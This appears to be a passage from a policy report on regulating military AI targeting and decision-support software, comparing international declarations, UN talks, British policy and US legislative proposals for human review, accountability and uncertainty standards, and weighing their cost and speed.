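The broadest international text on the subject is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 governments have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and includes no test of whether the training works, but a headquarters could test this with planted errors.

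Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Negotiators' drafts have included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. But as Dorsey notes, these talks have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. A draft definition from November 2024 describes systems that identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". An agreement based on that wording would not cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve, even if the person approves every recommendation.

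In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments to strengthen a draft treaty, still under negotiation, that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. A separate UN process, which held exchanges in June 2026, deals with military AI more generally. Human Rights Watch wants governments to use it to clarify how existing law applies and where new law is needed. That process is a better place to address decision support because it is not limited to weapons that act alone.

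Britain also plans to speed up its targeting. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on it beforehand. "Context-appropriate" is no more exact than the American directive's "appropriate", and both policies cover weapons in more detail than the software that prepares a commander's options.

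### What each proposal would change for a hurried reviewer

| Proposal | What the reviewer would gain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support | A system that someone has tested with its users, and a clear procedure for overriding it | The Pentagon decides how strict the rules are |
| Name an accountable commander | A senior person with a reason to ask whether the review works | One name may cover hundreds of strikes |
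| Require careful review of every AI-generated target | Permission to hold a strike until the check is finished | "Careful" needs a minimum standard of evidence |
| Set a military standard for uncertainty estimates | A score with a known meaning and a record of where it holds | Time, and errors that the score does not measure |
| Enforce existing duties | Protection from commanders who set an impossible pace | Investigators usually arrive after the harm |

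Extending the directive is the most practical first step, because its system of reviews and tests already exists. The extension would also cover analysts early in the process, whom most of the other bills overlook. But it will achieve little if a headquarters can comply by showing that its software has an override button.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* proposes a named commander who, according to Just Security, would have to answer under military and international law for either a single engagement or a whole class of them. A commander who answers for one strike can read its file. For a class such as "all strikes on vehicles this month," the commander can't read every file but does control the number of reviewers and the daily quota. The rule should make that commander responsible for the pace of review, because naming only the officer who gives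 the last approval could create another moral crumple zone.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways's rule that operators must carefully review every AI-generated target does the most to relieve pressure on the reviewer, because strikes can't happen faster than the reviews. The rule needs to define review as something an inspector can verify, such as opening a recent image and one source outside the system. Otherwise, a headquarters can comply by having someone click through each target in 20 seconds.

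A standard for uncertainty estimates would help with a problem that the other proposals mostly ignore. It could require every score to be accompanied by the claim it refers to, where and when testers checked it, and how many high-scoring cases they used. It could also require a visible "not tested here" label when conditions change. This would give Gillibrand's referral rule a reliable basis. The standard would have done little at Minab unless it also covered the age of the database entry.

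The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would rather enforce the duties that armed forces already have than blame AI. This approach avoids a debate about which software counts as AI, and it also applies to a careless planner working from a paper list. It keeps attention on people's choices, such as cutting civilian-protection staff or ignoring a warning. But enforcement requires evidence and someone willing to use it. If a military withholds its inquiry and keeps no record of what reviewers saw, outsiders can't tell an honest mistake from a failure to take precautions. The reporting and record-keeping rules in the bills would make existing law easier to enforce.

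### Cost, speed and rivals

These proposals need staff and money. The Senate bill would give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang. Without enough testers, a rule could delay useful systems and still let bad ones through.

Review itself may be less demanding. Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, an average of 425 a day. Checking each target for half an hour would take about 213 hours a day, or 18 analysts on 12-hour shifts. Two independent checks of each would take 36 analysts. Busy days would require several times as many, and some targets need hours of work, but a force that can strike 425 targets a day can probably provide enough analysts.

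Speed is a more serious objection. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which is wary of autonomous targeting, acknowledges that AI processes information at a speed and scale no human team can match. Retired Air Force general Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that mission-planning AI "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that controls would constrain it unnecessarily and that officials would be slow to loosen them as the software improved. Regular retesting would help, because commanders could justify shorter checks for some targets if it showed that a system's errors had fallen far enough in the conditions where a force used it.

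The rules can also treat urgent cases differently. Directive 3000.09 already exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from its senior-level review. A similar exception for decision support would let a ship's crew respond to an incoming missile without giving planners a reason to skip checks before striking a building.

Rivals may not accept such limits, and an army that checks every target could let launchers escape that its opponent would have hit. That is a reason to keep new requirements for moving targets short and to practise meeting them quickly. The existing duties to verify targets and protect civilians still bind a state even when its enemy ignores them.
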